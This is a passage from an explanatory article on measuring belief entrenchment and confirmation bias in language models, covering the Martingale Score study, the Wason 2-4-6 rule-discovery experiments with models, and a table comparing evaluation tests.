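change in belief = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × prior belief + error

The score is the slope β<sub>1</sub>. Suppose that a model starts four questions with beliefs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and ends with 0.05, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.95. The changes are −0.05, −0.10, +0.10 and +0.05. The average prior is 0.5 and the average change is zero, so:

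β<sub>1</sub> = [(−0.4)(−0.05) + (−0.2)(−0.10) + (0.2)(0.10) + (0.4)(0.05)] / [0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4²] = 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2

A positive score means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which He et al. call *belief entrenchment*.

They tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and decisions on papers submitted to ICLR. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and assigned a probability to the belief expressed at each step. Two people who rated small samples agreed with it fairly well, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. These are the scores per step when a model reasoned alone with no system prompt:

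| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All but the first figure are statistically significant. A score of 0.1 means that two beliefs that start 50 percentage points apart are 55 points apart after one step. If the same thing happened at every step, they would be 80 points apart after five. The paper's abstract describes forecasting as especially prone to entrenchment, but its forecasting scores are the lowest of the three domains.

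System prompts changed the average score only slightly. It was 0.082 with a prompt to hold on to prior beliefs, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.072 with a prompt to think critically. Across all prompts, 51 of the 54 scores for a model reasoning alone were positive. The three negative scores came from paper decisions under the prompt meant to increase entrenchment. Perhaps that prompt made the models start with beliefs near 0 or 1, which left little room to move further. Having two copies of a model debate the question removed any significant entrenchment on forecasts, but not on paper decisions.

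On forecasts, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero were less accurate. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25. For a model reasoning alone, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with one above 0.25. They found no convincing link for paper acceptance decisions, possibly because those decisions are themselves noisy. They describe the link on forecasts as causal, but a correlation between setups can't establish that, even after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

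A positive score doesn't necessarily mean bias. If 80% of the claims that a model initially rates at 0.7 turn out to be true, moving to 0.8 is correct, and the error is in the overcautious starting estimate. A model might also settle on an answer before it writes anything, then open with a hedged sentence and end with a firm one. The judge would then record growing confidence even though the model's confidence hadn't changed. The poorer accuracy on forecasts suggests that overcautious starts aren't the main explanation there, but the opinion questions can't be checked this way because they have no outcomes.

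The score also misses some of the simplest failures:

| What the model does | Final beliefs after 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 | Martingale Score | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves further the way it leaned | 0.05, 0.2, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never updates | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises every belief a little | 0.15, 0.35, 0.75, 0.95 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Always ends at 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −1 | +0.4 |

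A model that ignores all evidence gets a perfect score. One that always ends at 0.9 gets −1, because each belief changes by 0.9 minus its starting value. The −1 shows that something is wrong, but it looks like the opposite of entrenchment, and a model that always ended at 0.1 would get the same score. The third row matters most for steering, because a prompt that pushes every belief towards the favoured answer by the same amount changes only β<sub>0</sub> and leaves the slope at zero. Anyone using the score to look for steering should therefore also report the average change.

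Changing the evidence exposes both extreme cases, the model that never updates and the model that moves to 0.9 whatever it reads. Each ends at the same belief whether it reads a study or a version with the opposite result. Comparing the study with a blank document also works, because the first model's final belief is the same for both and the second jumps to 0.9 even after reading the blank. Reversing only the question is less reliable, because a model that never updates can pass if its starting beliefs are consistent, such as 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its denial.

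### Looking for evidence that could refute a guess

In all these tests, the researcher chooses the evidence. An agent that gathers its own evidence can entrench a belief without misreading anything, by never looking for evidence that might contradict it. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three.

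Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "numbers that rise by two", when it is "any increasing numbers". If they propose 10, 12, 14, the answer is yes under either rule, so the likelihood ratio between the two rules stays at 1 however many such sets they try. If they propose 1, 2, 3, the answer would be no under their guess, but it is yes, so this one test refutes the guess.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, turned this into a game for language models. In each of up to 45 turns, a model states its current guess, proposes three numbers and is told whether they fit the hidden rule. The researchers measured how often the model found the rule, and the ratio of proposals that contradicted its current guess to proposals that agreed with it. They ran 80 games with each of eleven setups, five with models that answered directly and six with models that reasoned at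 length first.

The models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their own guess. The ratio of proposals that contradicted the guess to proposals that fitted it ranged from 0.14 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning (about one proposal in eight contradicted its guess) to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B without reasoning. Success rates ranged from 6% of games for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within each group, models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, as people did in Wason's study.

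However, the ratio doesn't reliably track success across the two groups. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, but its success rate rose from 33% to 41%. Proposing numbers that fit one's guess can also be useful. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, the answer can be no, which refutes the guess. The researchers acknowledge this and used mostly broad rules, for which proposing numbers that don't fit the guess is the better strategy.

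They also tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to take a property of its last proposal and construct one with the opposite property. *Dual-Goal* tells it that there are two rules to discover, called DAX and MED, and replaces "yes" and "no" with those names. Since MED covers everything that DAX excludes, the model has a reason to explore both. Averaging the reported success rates gives:

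| Models | Original instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reason at length | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The average improvement given in the paper's abstract, from 42% to 56%, matches only the first row. Dual-Goal made the second group slightly worse on average, perhaps because two rules are hard to track without working through them in writing.

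Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned models to behave the same way without these instructions. The fine-tuned models also did better on another discovery task, the Blicket test, and at correcting their own wrong answers in mathematics. This suggests that the habit of looking for counterexamples can carry over to other tasks. But the models were testing their own guesses, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would test a user's favoured conclusion as hard.

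### Which test to use

Reversing the evidence is the most direct of these tests for arbitrary inference, because a conclusion that doesn't depend on the input will stay the same when the evidence points the other way. It is also one of the harder tests to construct, since the original and reversed evidence have to be equally strong. Tests with duplicated data or missing images take minutes to prepare, so they are a sensible first check.

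| Test | What it detects | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated or randomly labelled data | Differences reported where there are none | A model that never reports a difference | A copied or shuffled dataset, and one with a planted difference for comparison |
| Missing or blank input | Answers written without the evidence | A model that recognizes blanks but doesn't read real inputs | The same question with and without the input, over several runs |
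| Wrong input of the right kind | Answers based on the question alone | Misreading of the correct input | A check that the wrong input doesn't happen to fit the question |
| Reversed question | A leaning towards yes or no | A false belief applied consistently | Questions with strictly opposite answers, asked several times in separate conversations |
| Reversed evidence | Conclusions that stay the same whatever the evidence shows | The difference between bias and a justified firm belief, if one records only the final verdict | Two equally strong versions of the evidence |
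| Martingale Score | Beliefs that move further the way they already leaned | Failure to update, and an equal push on every belief | Many questions, beliefs recorded at two points, and a reliable way to measure them |
| Rule discovery | Failure to look for evidence against a guess | Misreading of evidence that somebody else supplies | A hidden rule, automatic feedback and a record of each guess |
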